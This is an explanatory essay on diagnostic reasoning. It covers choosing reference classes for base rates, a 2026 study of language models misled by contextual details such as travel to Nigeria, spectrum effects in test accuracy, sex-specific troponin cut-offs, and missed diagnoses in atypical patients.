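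Partial pooling deals with small samples, but someone still has to choose the larger group. In the Madrid data, 302 of the 328 patients had come from sub-Saharan Africa, but only 7 of the 25 ordinary travellers had. Most of the other travellers had been to Latin America or Asia, where the risk of malaria is usually lower. Moving the estimate from 8% towards 33% probably makes it worse for a tourist back from Thailand, and 8% was a poor starting point for one back from Nigeria. A better method is to group the patients by destination first and pool within each destination.

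### One added detail

When a user mentions a trip, a job or a sick relative, that detail may change which reference class an AI advisor should use, or it may hardly matter. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, a 2026 study from Mount Sinai in New York, Nadkarni and Omar tested how language models handle such details.

The researchers wrote 100 "case families" about common complaints such as headaches, chest pain and tiredness. Each family had two versions, identical except that one included an extra detail, such as the patient's travel, work or family history. The detail brought to mind a plausible but less probable diagnosis, which they called the "lure". In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and muscle aches for five days, and the intended answer is an upper respiratory tract infection. The second version adds that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago.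 This makes malaria the lure, but the intended answer stays the same.

The task was to choose the most probable of four diagnoses, which were the same in both versions. Nadkarni and Omar gave all 100 case families to 22 models and collected 92,000 answers. They gave 21 of the families to 47 clinicians (37 doctors, eight medical students and two others), each of whom answered 12 questions with the detail and 12 without. On these 21 families, the results were:

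| Who answered | Chose the lure, without the detail | Chose the lure, with it | Chose the intended answer, without the detail | Chose the intended answer, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Three frontier models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

The frontier models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest available to the researchers in June 2026. Every model chose the lure more often than the clinicians did, at rates ranging from 53.6% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemma 4 26B, a small open model.

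These 21 case families aren't typical of the full set, however. Across all 100, the frontier models chose the lure 22.6% of the time without the detail and 50.7% with it. For the other 79, the rates work out to about 29% and 48%, so the detail raised the rate by about 20 percentage points, compared with 59 in the 21. Without the detail, the frontier models also chose the intended answer in only about 56% of the other 79 cases. Either the models were bad at these cases or some of the intended answers are debatable. The clinicians didn't see these cases, so their answers can't help decide which.

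Nadkarni and Omar also tried two other instructions on all 100 case families. One told the models to prioritise base rates and the full clinical picture. The other told them to avoid missing rare or serious diseases. The frontier models responded strongly to both:

| Instruction | Chose the lure, without the detail | Chose the lure, with it | Chose the intended answer, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
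| Neutral | 22.6% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Base rates | 15.9% | 25.6% | 68.5% |
| Rare or serious | 42.2% | 73.5% | 23.5% |

With the base-rate instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended answer about 75% of the time, with or without the detail. The 20 models in the study's main panel improved less, choosing the lure in 35.1% of cases with the detail, down from 57.9%.

The base-rate instruction nearly identifies the misleading details for the models. It lists travel, animal exposure, family history and occupation, and calls such details "non-decisive unless they materially change the probability". The "unless" is correct, but the models still have to determine when a detail changes the probability, which is the reference class problem again. The rare-or-serious instruction has a different flaw as a test. Nadkarni and Omar scored the answers as if it asked for the most probable diagnosis, which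 it doesn't, so some of the "errors" came from models following the instruction.

The researchers switched off any reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, because many of the models didn't have one. A model that first worked out how common malaria is after a trip to Nigeria might answer differently. The explanations suggest that models often skipped this step. In a sample of answers to the neutral instruction, Nadkarni and Omar found language about base rates in 39.8% of explanations when the detail was absent but only 29.4% when it was present.

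### Is the trip to Nigeria a lure?

Nadkarni and Omar say malaria is far less likely than a common viral illness, even after the trip. Readers can check this against malaria statistics.

Without the trip, malaria is extremely unlikely in a country like Britain. According to TravelHealthPro's *UKHSA publishes 2022 and 2023 UK malaria cases in returned travellers*, the disease now occurs there only in people who have travelled. TravelHealthPro's *UKHSA publishes travel-associated infections report* gives a provisional total of 1,629 cases in 2025. Even if all of these cases had been in young men, and only a million young men had a fever that year, malaria would have caused less than 0.2% of the fevers.

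Figures for malaria after a trip to Africa vary enormously. *Arthropod-borne diseases among travellers arriving in Europe from Africa, 2015 to 2019* reports 28.8 cases per 100,000 travellers, or about 0.03%. Those travellers are the wrong reference class for this man, because most of them were well and he has a fever.

The figure is much higher in data from GeoSentinel, an international network of travel and tropical medicine clinics. In *Regional Variation in Travel-related Illness acquired in Africa, March 1997–May 2011*, Mendelson, Han and colleagues (2014) report malaria in 1,809 of 2,607 patients (69%) who had a febrile illness after visiting West Africa. This is probably too high for the man in the example, because specialist clinics attract people who are likely to have tropical diseases, and the network may have put many patients with a fever and a cough in another category. In *Fever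 in returned travelers*, an earlier analysis of GeoSentinel data, 35% of patients with a fever had a "febrile systemic illness", and 14% had a fever with a respiratory illness.

Malaria is less common among travellers seen in emergency departments than among those referred to specialists. *Imported diseases in travellers presenting to the emergency department* (Desmet, Henckaerts and colleagues, 2023) found malaria in about 38 of the 173 patients (22%) in Leuven, Belgium, who had been to sub-Saharan Africa and were tested for it. *High rate of undiagnosed cases of fever among returning travelers* (Caronni, Pieruzzi and colleagues) found it in 69 of 399 such patients (17%) in Milan. *Etiology and outcome of fever after a stay in the tropics* reports 35% after a stay in Africa, but Desmet and colleagues say that study included many patients referred to a tropical medicine institute.

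The man's symptoms also count. In Leuven, respiratory symptoms had a likelihood ratio of 0.34 for malaria, and muscle aches had one of 1.35. Multiplying the odds by both gives:

| Patients with a fever | Source | Malaria | Malaria with a cough and muscle aches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, after sub-Saharan Africa | Caronni and colleagues | 17% | 9% |
| Leuven, after sub-Saharan Africa | Desmet and colleagues | 22% | 11% |
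| Tropical medicine institute, after Africa | *Etiology and outcome of fever after a stay in the tropics* | 35% | 20% |
| GeoSentinel clinics, after West Africa | Mendelson and colleagues | 69% | 51% |

These estimates are rough. Only five of the 40 malaria patients in Leuven had respiratory symptoms, so the confidence interval for that likelihood ratio runs from 0.15 to 0.79. That uncertainty alone means the Leuven estimate could be anywhere from 5% to 23%. The calculation also assumes that coughs and muscle aches are independent. Base rates also change over time. In Milan, the share of all febrile travellers who had malaria fell from 12.4% in 2018 to 3.9% in 2024.

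Nadkarni and Omar's cases are set in general clinics and urgent care, so the first two rows fit best. On those figures, their answer is probably right, and a model that ranks malaria first overestimates its probability. But the answer depends on the cough. Among all the Leuven patients who had been to sub-Saharan Africa, malaria was about three times as common as influenza and unspecified upper respiratory infections combined (38 cases against 12). Near Madrid, Garcia-Ruiz de Morales and colleagues found 108 cases of malaria and 79 upper respiratory infections.

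The trip raises the probability of malaria about a hundredfold, from under 0.2% to around 20%, before the cough is considered, so calling it a lure isn't useful. An advisor that ignored the trip would be using the base rate for the wrong group. Here, prioritising base rates means taking the trip seriously, because it determines which base rate applies.

Guidelines for doctors treat it this way. *Post-Travel Evaluation of the Ill Traveler* (Huits, Hamer and Libman, 2026) advises using disease rates in the region visited as the starting probability, and ruling out malaria in everyone who develops a fever after returning from an area where it is endemic. *Fever in the Returning Traveler* (Van Dessel, Vanbrabant and colleagues, 2026) stresses that most fevers after travel have ordinary causes such as influenza, which supports Nadkarni and Omar's choice of answer. But it also recommends prompt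 malaria testing for travellers from affected areas, and lists a dry cough and muscle aches among the symptoms of malaria.

So the best advice is something like "this is probably a virus, but get a malaria test today", because a 10% chance of malaria is well above any sensible threshold for a blood test. None of the four options allowed that answer, so we can't tell from the study whether a model would send the man for a test or tell him to rest.

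Doctors sometimes miss malaria because they assume the symptoms have a more ordinary cause. In 19 of 72 malaria cases in Milan (26%), the disease had been missed at an earlier medical visit. Desmet and colleagues describe a patient who saw a general practitioner after five days of shivering and weakness. The practitioner prescribed paracetamol and didn't order a blood smear. On the ninth day of illness, the patient reached the emergency department with severe malaria and impaired consciousness, and needed intensive care.

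### Finding the right group by asking

Travelers back from Africa are still a very broad group. In the GeoSentinel data, malaria accounted for 69% of febrile illnesses after visits to West Africa but only 2% after visits to Southern Africa, where tick bite fever was the leading cause. Even travelers back from South Africa can be too broad a group. Huits and colleagues note that malaria occurs in parts of the country's northeast but not in Cape Town.

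The reason for the trip matters too. Going by the Milan figures, about 40% of febrile travellers who had visited friends and relatives had malaria, compared with 13% of those who travelled for work or volunteering and 2% of tourists. These rates cover all destinations, so some of the difference may reflect where people went. Still, the 40% is very close to the 39% from the hospital near Madrid.

An advisor can also ask whether the man took malaria tablets. Garcia-Ruiz de Morales and colleagues found no malaria in the 18 patients who had taken them correctly, but 101 cases among the 278 who hadn't taken them. This result is reassuring, but 18 patients are too few to be conclusive, and Huits and colleagues recommend testing for malaria whether or not the patient took tablets.

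The length of the trip could also matter. The most dangerous form of malaria, falciparum, usually takes 6 to 30 days to cause symptoms. This man came back about a week ago and has been ill for five days, so he fell ill about two days after returning. Malaria would be very unlikely if he had spent only one night in Nigeria, but the timing would fit if he had spent two weeks there.

With these answers, an advisor can choose a much better reference class than either "young men with a fever" or "people back from Africa". The advisor still needs a correct rate for that group, which a language model may not have because its associations between groups and diseases can be distorted.

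### Cases where the detail is right

Nadkarni and Omar revised or removed any case in which the detail could plausibly make the lure the correct answer, so the lure is never the best answer in the final set. A model could therefore avoid every lure by following the rule "never choose the diagnosis that the detail suggests". The cases test how well a model resists a misleading detail, but not whether it would use a detail that pointed to the correct diagnosis.

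This matters most for the base-rate instruction. It made the models choose the lure less often, which could only help their scores. But in practice, some people back from Nigeria with a fever and a cough do have malaria, and the study can't be used to estimate how many of these tail cases the instruction would cause a model to miss.

Clinicians chose the intended answer 86.3% of the time in the versions without the detail and 54.6% of the time in the versions with it. The researchers cite the first figure as one of two defences of their design, saying it supports the answer key, but nobody disputes the key for those versions. In the versions with the detail, clinicians chose the lure 157 times. They gave "judged most probable" as the reason 52 times and "ruling out a serious diagnosis" only twice. The clinicians may have been wrong, but the researchers can't use their answers to confirm the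 key for these versions.

The other defence is that each comparison is within the same case, which does make the claim that the detail changed the answers independent of how common any disease is. The study shows convincingly that the detail changed the models' answers far more than the clinicians'. But whether a particular change was a mistake depends on how common the disease is.

A fuller test would include pairs of cases in which the same kind of detail should lead to different answers. For example, Desmet and colleagues found that a low platelet count had a likelihood ratio of 6.03 for malaria. If the base rate is 22%, as in Leuven, a feverish traveller with a low platelet count has about a 63% chance of malaria, so malaria is the best answer. If the base rate is 2%, as for Southern Africa, the same blood result gives only about an 11% chance. An instruction that made the model choose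 malaria less often, by the same amount in both cases, would make it distrust travel details in general without helping it use base rates.

A made-up example shows how much the missing cases could matter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 feverish travellers have malaria, and that a model recommends a test only when it names malaria as the most probable diagnosis. Suppose also that the base-rate instruction cuts the share of patients it recommends testing from 50.7% to 25.6%, the same drop as in the frontier models' choice of the lure, and that the drop is equal for patients with and without malaria. The instruction would then prevent about 226 needless tests, but the model would miss about 25 more cases of malaria. The instruction would do more harm than good if a missed case does more than nine times the harm of a needless test. The test is a blood smear, and malaria caused nine of the 11 deaths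 that Mendelson and colleagues recorded among nearly 17,000 ill travellers.

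## Why the same finding means different things in different groups

An advisor that has found the right base rate still needs a likelihood ratio, and the published one may have been measured in a different kind of patient. A test's sensitivity and specificity both vary between groups, sometimes enough to change the advice.

The urine dipstick, a cheap test for urinary tract infection, is a good example. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) compared dipstick results with laboratory cultures, which grow bacteria from the urine, for 366 adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before the dipstick test, clinicians recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of an infection. In the 107 patients given an estimate above 50%, who had many of the usual symptoms, the dipstick caught 92% of infections. In the other 259 it caught only 56%, even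 though the laboratory staff didn't know the clinicians' estimates.

The 56% is imprecise. The abstract gives its confidence interval as 3% to 79%, but the lower limit is probably a misprint, because catching 10 of 18 infections would give 56% with an interval of 31% to 79%. Either way, the interval doesn't overlap with the 82% to 98% interval for typical patients.

### Mild disease and look-alikes

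This variation is called the *spectrum effect*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned in 1978 that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Other researchers later called this "spectrum bias". Mulherin and Miller questioned the name in 2002, and Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer "effect", because the variation is real and would exist even if every study were perfect. "Spectrum bias" is still a good name for the mistake of ignoring the variation.

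Doctors already sense part of the explanation, as Montori, Wyer and colleagues remark in *Tips for learners of evidence-based medicine*: a test may do better when the disease is more severe. Sensitivity is an average over everyone who has the disease, so it depends on how many of them are severely ill:

sensitivity = share severe × detection rate in severe cases + share mild × detection rate in mild cases

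Suppose a test catches 95% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. Its sensitivity is 86% in a hospital where 80% of cases are severe, and 59% in a local clinic where 20% are severe.

Specificity is an average over everyone without the disease, so it is lower in groups where many people have other conditions that cause the same finding. B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, also rises in kidney failure and in high blood pressure in the lungs. A study that compared heart failure patients with healthy volunteers would therefore find few false alarms, but a doctor using the test on a kidney ward would find many.

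The worst studies compare severe cases with healthy controls. Catalog of Bias' *Spectrum bias* cites a review in which such studies overstated the diagnostic odds ratio (the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one) almost fivefold. The confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37, so this estimate is very uncertain. Other studies that recruited cases and controls separately gave similar results to studies that followed a single group of patients.

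So it matters who the controls were. An older stroke score for dizzy patients had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 41.4%. Tissot van Patot and colleagues think these figures are likely to be too optimistic, because half the people in that study had had a stroke or a mini-stroke. Their concern is reasonable for the sensitivity, since all the cases were ill enough to be on a neurology ward. But the controls were on the ward too, and many of them probably had illnesses that resemble a stroke, so the specificity might well be higher among ordinary dizzy patients.

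### Why the base rate alone can't fix the ratio

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a disease defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, as diabetes is by blood sugar. Measurement error mostly misclassifies people close to the cut-off. When the researchers lowered the population's average, fewer people had the disease, and a larger share of those who did were close to the cut-off. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each by about 30% over the range they tried, and the likelihood ratios changed as much as tenfold.

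In that simulation, a positive result was stronger evidence in low-risk groups than in high-risk ones, and a negative result was weaker evidence. An advisor that applied a hospital's ratios to low-risk people would therefore give too little weight to a positive result and too much to a negative one.

The base rate doesn't determine the likelihood ratio, so an advisor can't look up the base rate and adjust the ratio from that alone. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In the first, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, for a negative likelihood ratio of about 0.16. The second consisted of two well-separated groups, one clearly ill and one clearly healthy. There, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, for a negative likelihood ratio of about 0.02.

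Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between a test's accuracy and how common the disease was. They also cite an exercise test for heart disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100–140 and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. If the prior probability of heart disease is 20%, a positive result raises it to 81% in the first group and 49% in the second.

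### The trouble with a reassuring negative

Usher-Smith and colleagues give a made-up example of a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection in patients with cold-like symptoms, 10% of whom have one. One study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another tested the general population and found 72% and 92%. The researchers work out what a positive result would mean, and the same sums can be done for a negative one:

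| Source of the accuracy figures | Ratio for a positive | 10% rises to | Ratio for a negative | 10% falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinics | 32 | 78% | 0.03 | 0.3% |
| General population | 9 | 50% | 0.30 | 3.3% |

The doctor has the right base rate in both rows. Using the hospital figures overstates the risk after a positive result by about half and understates the risk after a negative result by a factor of ten.

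The dipstick leads to the same problem. Suppose a patient with one vague symptom has a 20% chance of infection before testing, and the dipstick is negative. The 1992 abstract doesn't give the specificity, so this example assumes it is 80% in everyone. The negative likelihood ratio is then 0.10 for typical patients (8% divided by 80%) and 0.55 for the others (44% divided by 80%). An advisor that starts from the correct 20% but uses the typical ratio will report a 2.4% chance of infection, when the real chance is about 12%. Among 1,000 such patients, the test would miss 88 infections, compared with the 16 predicted from the miss rate in typical patients.

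The conclusion hardly depends on the assumed specificity. Even if the dipstick never gave a false positive in patients with few symptoms, the ratio would be 0.44, and the chance of infection would still be 10%.

The mild or unusual symptoms that make the base rate low can also make the test more likely to miss the disease. When they do, the advisor is using an accuracy figure that was correct for other patients. This mistake is easy to make because the low base rate and the negative test look like two separate reasons not to worry.

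A low prior limits the damage from this error. If the patient's initial chance of infection had been 2%, the two ratios would have given 0.2% and 1.1%, and a doctor might reasonably do nothing in either case. The error matters when the threshold for acting lies between the right and wrong answers. With a dangerous disease, the threshold is often low enough for that to happen.

### The dizziness tests again

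HINTS, the bedside eye examination for dizzy patients, shows how large the error can be. In the Dutch PROVIDE trial, Verhagen, Ros and colleagues assessed HINTS Plus, which adds a hearing check, in 800 adults with continuous dizziness. None had obvious neurological signs such as weakness, and patients could take part without having nystagmus. The doctor who first treated each patient did the examination, and an expert panel made the final diagnosis using MRI scans and three months of follow-up.

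The sensitivity was 39% and the specificity 82%. A warning had a likelihood ratio of 2.11, and an all-clear had one of 0.75. The reported predictive values imply that about 13% of the patients had a cause in the brain. An advisor that knew this base rate but used the likelihood ratio of 0.03 from the specialists' examinations in 2013 would put the risk of a brain cause after an all-clear at about 0.4%, when it was actually 10%.

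Verhagen and colleagues suggest three likely reasons: different patients, examiners who weren't specialists, and a test fitted too closely to the patients its inventors developed it on. The trial can't separate their effects. The patients are surely part of the explanation, because excluding people with obvious signs leaves the strokes that are hardest to recognise. Klein and colleagues note that only a small minority of dizzy emergency patients meet the criteria of the studies in which HINTS did well.

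However, including people without nystagmus doesn't easily explain why the test missed so many strokes. HINTS counts normal eye movements in the head impulse test as a sign of stroke, so including people with healthy balance organs should mainly cause false alarms. *Diagnostic Errors in the Acutely Dizzy Patient* describes such a fall in specificity. It also warns that doctors sometimes call a HINTS result "normal" or "abnormal", when they should call it only "central" (the brain) or "peripheral" (the inner ear). A doctor who took normal eye movements as a sign that there was no stroke would miss strokes, and this may have happened in the trial.

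The type of stroke matters too. The anterior inferior cerebellar artery (AICA) supplies part of the brain and usually the inner ear, so a blockage there can look like an ear problem. According to Anburajan, Kattah and Wang (2026), HINTS detected only 73.3% of AICA strokes, and adding a check for sudden hearing loss in one ear raised this to 91.1%. New hearing loss is therefore evidence of stroke in itself, and it also makes a reassuring eye examination weaker evidence against stroke. An advisor that multiplied separate likelihood ratios for the two findings would miss the second effect.

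Age makes the biggest difference to how well the ABCD2 risk score detects strokes. It caught only 17.6% of strokes in Newman-Toker and colleagues' patients under 50. Subtracting those patients from the total shows that it caught about 69% in everyone else. The young group was small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The score misses more strokes in young people because they don't get the point for age and seldom have high blood pressure or diabetes, which also add points. It also gives no points for a tear in a neck artery, a leading cause of stroke at their age.

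HINTS should hold up better in young patients because it tests how the brain and ear are working rather than whether the patient has the usual risk factors, but there is little direct evidence for this. *Age-dependent Sensitivity and Specificity of ABCD2 and HINTS-plus for Acute Vertigo Diagnosis*, a 2025 conference abstract by Koohi, Sacks and colleagues, covers 70 patients referred to a specialist clinic in London. It reports that HINTS Plus and neurological signs strongly predicted stroke, particularly in younger patients. Despite its title, the abstract gives no sensitivity or specificity for any age group, and 70 patients who had already been referred are a narrow sample.

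### Which differences to believe

Every patient belongs to many groups, so an advisor who kept looking would always find a subgroup with a different accuracy. Some of these differences are real but unimportant, and others are due to chance.

*Evaluation of the diagnostic performance of the urine dipstick test*, a study in Kenyan hospitals, reports a sensitivity of 66.0% in women and 44.3% in men. This seems to show that the test is much worse for men. But its specificity was higher in men (82.2% against 67.4%), so the likelihood ratios are closer than the sensitivities suggest:

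| | Ratio for a positive | Ratio for a negative | Infected, after a positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.0 | 0.50 | 88.6% |
| Men | 2.5 | 0.68 | 73.9% |

A positive result is slightly stronger evidence of infection for a man than for a woman, but a negative one is somewhat less reassuring. In the last column, a woman with a positive result was still more likely to be infected, because the published figures imply that about 79% of the women had an infection, compared with 53% of the men. Anyone who judged the test by that column would mistake this difference in priors for a difference in the evidence.

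The same study reports a specificity of 100% in people aged 65 to 74. Its other percentages for that age group would fit 31 people with infections and four without. Four correct results out of four are compatible with a true specificity of 40%. Partial pooling, also used for base rates from small groups, reduces this problem by moving the subgroup's figure toward the overall figure. A known mechanism for the subgroup's difference, such as the missing age point in ABCD2, is a reason to move its figure less.

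An AI system that reads scans is also a test, and its accuracy depends on the patients in the same way. Suppose a developer tries one on scans from 1,000 people with strokes, 950 of them over 50. If the system finds 90% of the strokes in the older people and 50% in the younger ones, its overall sensitivity is 88%, which is correct but would badly mislead a doctor with a young patient. With only 50 young people, the confidence interval for their 50% runs from 36% to 64%, which is enough to reveal the problem. With ten young people, it would run from 19% to 81%.

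Training can make the gap worse. A system trained on few young patients has had little chance to learn what their strokes look like, and testing it on more of them would measure this weakness but not fix it. An AI advisor that receives "scan read as normal" from such a system needs to account for how often the system misses strokes in similar patients, just as it would for a disease missed by a negative dipstick.

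### One troponin cut-off or two?

Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged, and doctors measure it to diagnose heart attacks. The usual cut-off is the 99th centile, the level that only 1% of healthy people exceed. On high-sensitivity tests, this level is about twice as high in men as in women. A result of 20 nanograms per litre can therefore be unusual for a healthy woman but not for a healthy man. Cardiologists disagree about whether each sex should have its own cut-off.

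*Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) supports separate cut-offs with results from High-STEACS, a trial of 48,282 patients in ten Scottish hospitals. The hospitals began with an older test and a single cut-off of 40 or 50 ng/l, then switched at randomly assigned times to a high-sensitivity test with cut-offs of 16 ng/l for women and 34 ng/l for men. The new approach raised the number of women found to have heart muscle damage by 42%, from 3,521 to 4,991, and the number of men by 6%.

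The 42% reflects both the new test and the new cut-offs, which the hospitals introduced together. Of the 1,470 additional women, 569 had levels above 26 ng/l, the cut-off for both sexes combined, so the new test would have found them without a separate cut-off for women. The other 901 were found only because of the separate cut-off, which added about 22% to the number of women identified.

These 901 women were at much higher risk than women below the cut-off of 16. Within a year, 13.4% of them had another heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 13.0% of the 569 and about 2% of the women below the cut-off. Yet finding more women didn't improve outcomes. Among women with heart muscle damage, the share who had a heart attack or a cardiovascular death within a year was 18% before the change and 17% after it, and adjusting for differences between the patients removed that small improvement.

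That result is weak evidence about whether the cut-off was right, because a diagnosis does little good unless doctors act on it. After the change, 15% of the women with heart muscle damage had a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery, compared with 34% of the men, and fewer women received preventive drugs. Part of the gap may be justified, since more of the women had damage from causes other than a heart attack, but the gap persisted among patients with the classic kind of heart attack. Lee and colleagues also found that some treatments seemed to work less well in women, but this comparison is weak because doctors chose who received them.

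The case for a single cut-off comes from *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I* (Bima, 2025), which compared it with sex-specific cut-offs using the same test in 7,137 patients with a suspected heart attack. The table gives the accuracy of the first blood test. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, is the chance that a patient with a result below the cut-off is still having a heart attack.

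| Cut-off | Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Risk left after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.2 ng/l for all | Women | 77% | 93% | 4.0% |
| 26.2 ng/l for all | Men | 79% | 94% | 4.9% |
| 15.6 ng/l | Women | 85% | 91% | 2.8% |
| 34.2 ng/l | Men | 74% | 95% | 5.8% |

With one cut-off, the test is about equally accurate for both sexes. Separate cut-offs make it less accurate for men than for women. On these figures, the first test would then miss roughly 26 fewer heart attacks in women and 40 more in men, with almost no change in the number of false alarms. The choice of cut-off hardly affected the final diagnoses, which also drew on later blood tests. Twelve women gained a diagnosis of heart attack and 15 men lost one, together 0.4% of all patients. The effect looks larger among women alone, where 12 more diagnoses on top of 348 is an increase of 3.4%.

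The table also shows a spectrum effect. A cut-off that only 1% of healthy people exceed has a specificity of 99% among them, but in these patients its specificity was 91% for women and 95% for men. People who arrive at a hospital with chest pain but aren't having a heart attack often have other conditions, many of which also raise troponin. Studies of healthy volunteers can establish that the normal range differs between the sexes, but not which cut-off works best in an emergency department.

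The 2025 comparison has a circularity that a larger sample would not remove. Two cardiologists decided who had had a heart attack, once with each set of cut-offs, so the cut-offs helped define the disease that the test was supposed to detect. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the 12 extra women really had heart attacks.

The fourth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction recommended separate cut-offs for women and men in 2018, and the fifth reinforces that recommendation, according to the World Heart Federation's *A new definition of heart attack will help improve the diagnosis* (2026). The federation argues that separate cut-offs can help doctors avoid overlooking heart attacks in women. This is plausible, and the figures for sensitivity in women support it, but the definition is an expert consensus and doesn't supply the missing evidence on outcomes. NICE's *Recommendations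 for further research* asks for evidence on how separate cut-offs affect treatment and outcomes in both sexes.

Two randomised trials are testing sex-specific cut-offs. CODE-MI, a Canadian trial described in Veeva's *hs ctn optimizing the diagnosis of acute myocardial infarction injury in women*, tests whether a female cut-off improves women's diagnosis, treatment and prognosis, partly because doctors miss heart attacks in younger women. DANSPOT, described in Veeva's *a study of population and sex specific troponin cutoffs*, introduces separate cut-offs for men and women at 22 Danish centres, one after another, and follows patients of both sexes. Both trials could have the same problem as High-STEACS, where treatment stayed unequal even with a better test.

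The most useful missing figure is the risk for a man with a troponin of 20 ng/l. If his risk is much lower than a woman's at the same level, the same result means something different in the two sexes, and separate cut-offs are right. If the risks are equal, one cut-off makes sense, perhaps one below 26 ng/l. Lee and colleagues report that men below 34 ng/l had a low risk overall (about 3% in a year), but most of them were probably far below 34, so the risk at 20 could be higher.

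An AI advisor can give good advice to a woman with a result of 20 before the answer is known. Calling the result "negative" under one rule or "positive" under the other discards most of what the blood test measured. The advisor can instead tell her the level, explain that about 13% of women in this range in High-STEACS had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular causes within a year, and recommend a repeat blood test to see whether the level is rising.

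## Why diagnoses are missed in atypical patients

Doctors are more likely to miss a serious disease in patients who aren't typical of those who get it. *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department* (Pope et al., 2000) followed 10,689 patients who came to ten American hospitals with chest pain or similar symptoms. About 17% had acute cardiac ischemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. The hospitals mistakenly sent home 19 of the 889 patients with heart attacks (2.1%) and 22 of the 966 with unstable angina (2.3%).

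Those miss rates are low, but some patients were much more likely to be missed than others. Among people with ischemia, women under 55 had 6.7 times the odds of going home undiagnosed. The odds were 3.3 times as high for patients with a normal or unclear electrocardiogram (ECG), 2.7 times for those whose main complaint was breathlessness, and 2.2 times for nonwhite patients. For heart attacks alone, nonwhite patients had 4.5 times the odds.

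The 6.7 estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 32.5) because the study included only 41 missed patients. If other patients had a 2% chance of being sent home undiagnosed, a woman under 55 would have about a 12% chance, but anything from 3% to 40% would fit the data. The researchers also concluded that sending these patients home is associated with higher mortality, which is plausible, but the study could not establish it. Heart attack patients who were sent home were 1.9 times as likely to die as those who were hospitalised (interval 0.7 to 5.2).

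### Strokes in young adults

There is far more data on strokes. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues, 2014) examined 187,188 stroke admissions in nine American states, looking for emergency visits in the previous 30 days after which the patient had gone home. It counted 2,243 strokes (1.2% of admissions) as probable misses because the diagnosis at the earlier visit was a harmless headache or dizziness. Counting every diagnosis unrelated to stroke gave 23,809 potential misses (12.7%).

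Probable misses were most common in the young:

| Age | Probable misses, as a share of stroke admissions |
|---|---|
| 18–44 | 3.98% |
| 45–64 | 1.70% |
| 65–74 | 0.91% |
| 75 and over | 0.59% |

Women's odds of a probable missed diagnosis were about a third higher than men's. Black, Asian and Hispanic patients had 18% to 30% higher odds than white patients.

The researchers had billing records but no charts, so some of these visits may have been unrelated to the stroke. The timing suggests that most were related. Visits for headache and dizziness clustered in the few days before the stroke admission, while visits for back pain and abdominal pain were spread evenly across the 30 days.

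*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (Lin, Burke and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to estimate how many visits were coincidences. The study used the records of Americans aged 65 and over. Of those who had a stroke, 9.7% had gone home from an emergency department in the previous 30 days. Among people with similar health problems, 4.0% had done so in the 30 days before a randomly chosen date. The difference, 5.7 percentage points, is a better estimate of the share of strokes that doctors missed. The comparison also suggests that the 12.7% in the 2014 study includes many coincidences.

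Coincidence is a weaker explanation for the narrower count of probable misses. Headache and dizziness account for about 4% of all emergency visits that end with the patient going home. If 4% of people have an emergency visit that ends this way in a given month, about 0.17% would have one for headache or dizziness by chance. That could account for a fair part of the 0.59% in the oldest group, but very little of the 3.98% in the youngest. For coincidence to explain the youngest group's figure, young adults would need to visit for these complaints more than 20 times as often as this estimate assumes.

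The 3.98% figure is more likely too low than too high. It leaves out patients who died at home, patients who never came back, and patients whose doctors had diagnosed something other than headache or dizziness, such as a stomach infection. The smaller gap between women and men is less certain, because women have more harmless headaches and dizziness and so probably more coincidental visits.

### The national totals and their critics

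Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 279 studies for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*. They estimated that American emergency departments make over 7 million diagnostic errors a year, or 5.7% of visits, and that these errors cause over 250,000 deaths.

Emergency physicians objected before the review was published. In the *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022), their professional bodies pointed out that the estimate of deaths was based on a single death in one Canadian study. The 5.7% error rate came from one hospital in Spain and one in Switzerland, where emergency doctors' training differed greatly from that in the United States. According to ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023), the confidence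 interval for the death rate was 0.005% to 1.1%, or 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. The reviewers called this "implausibly wide" and substituted their own range of 0.1% to 0.4%.

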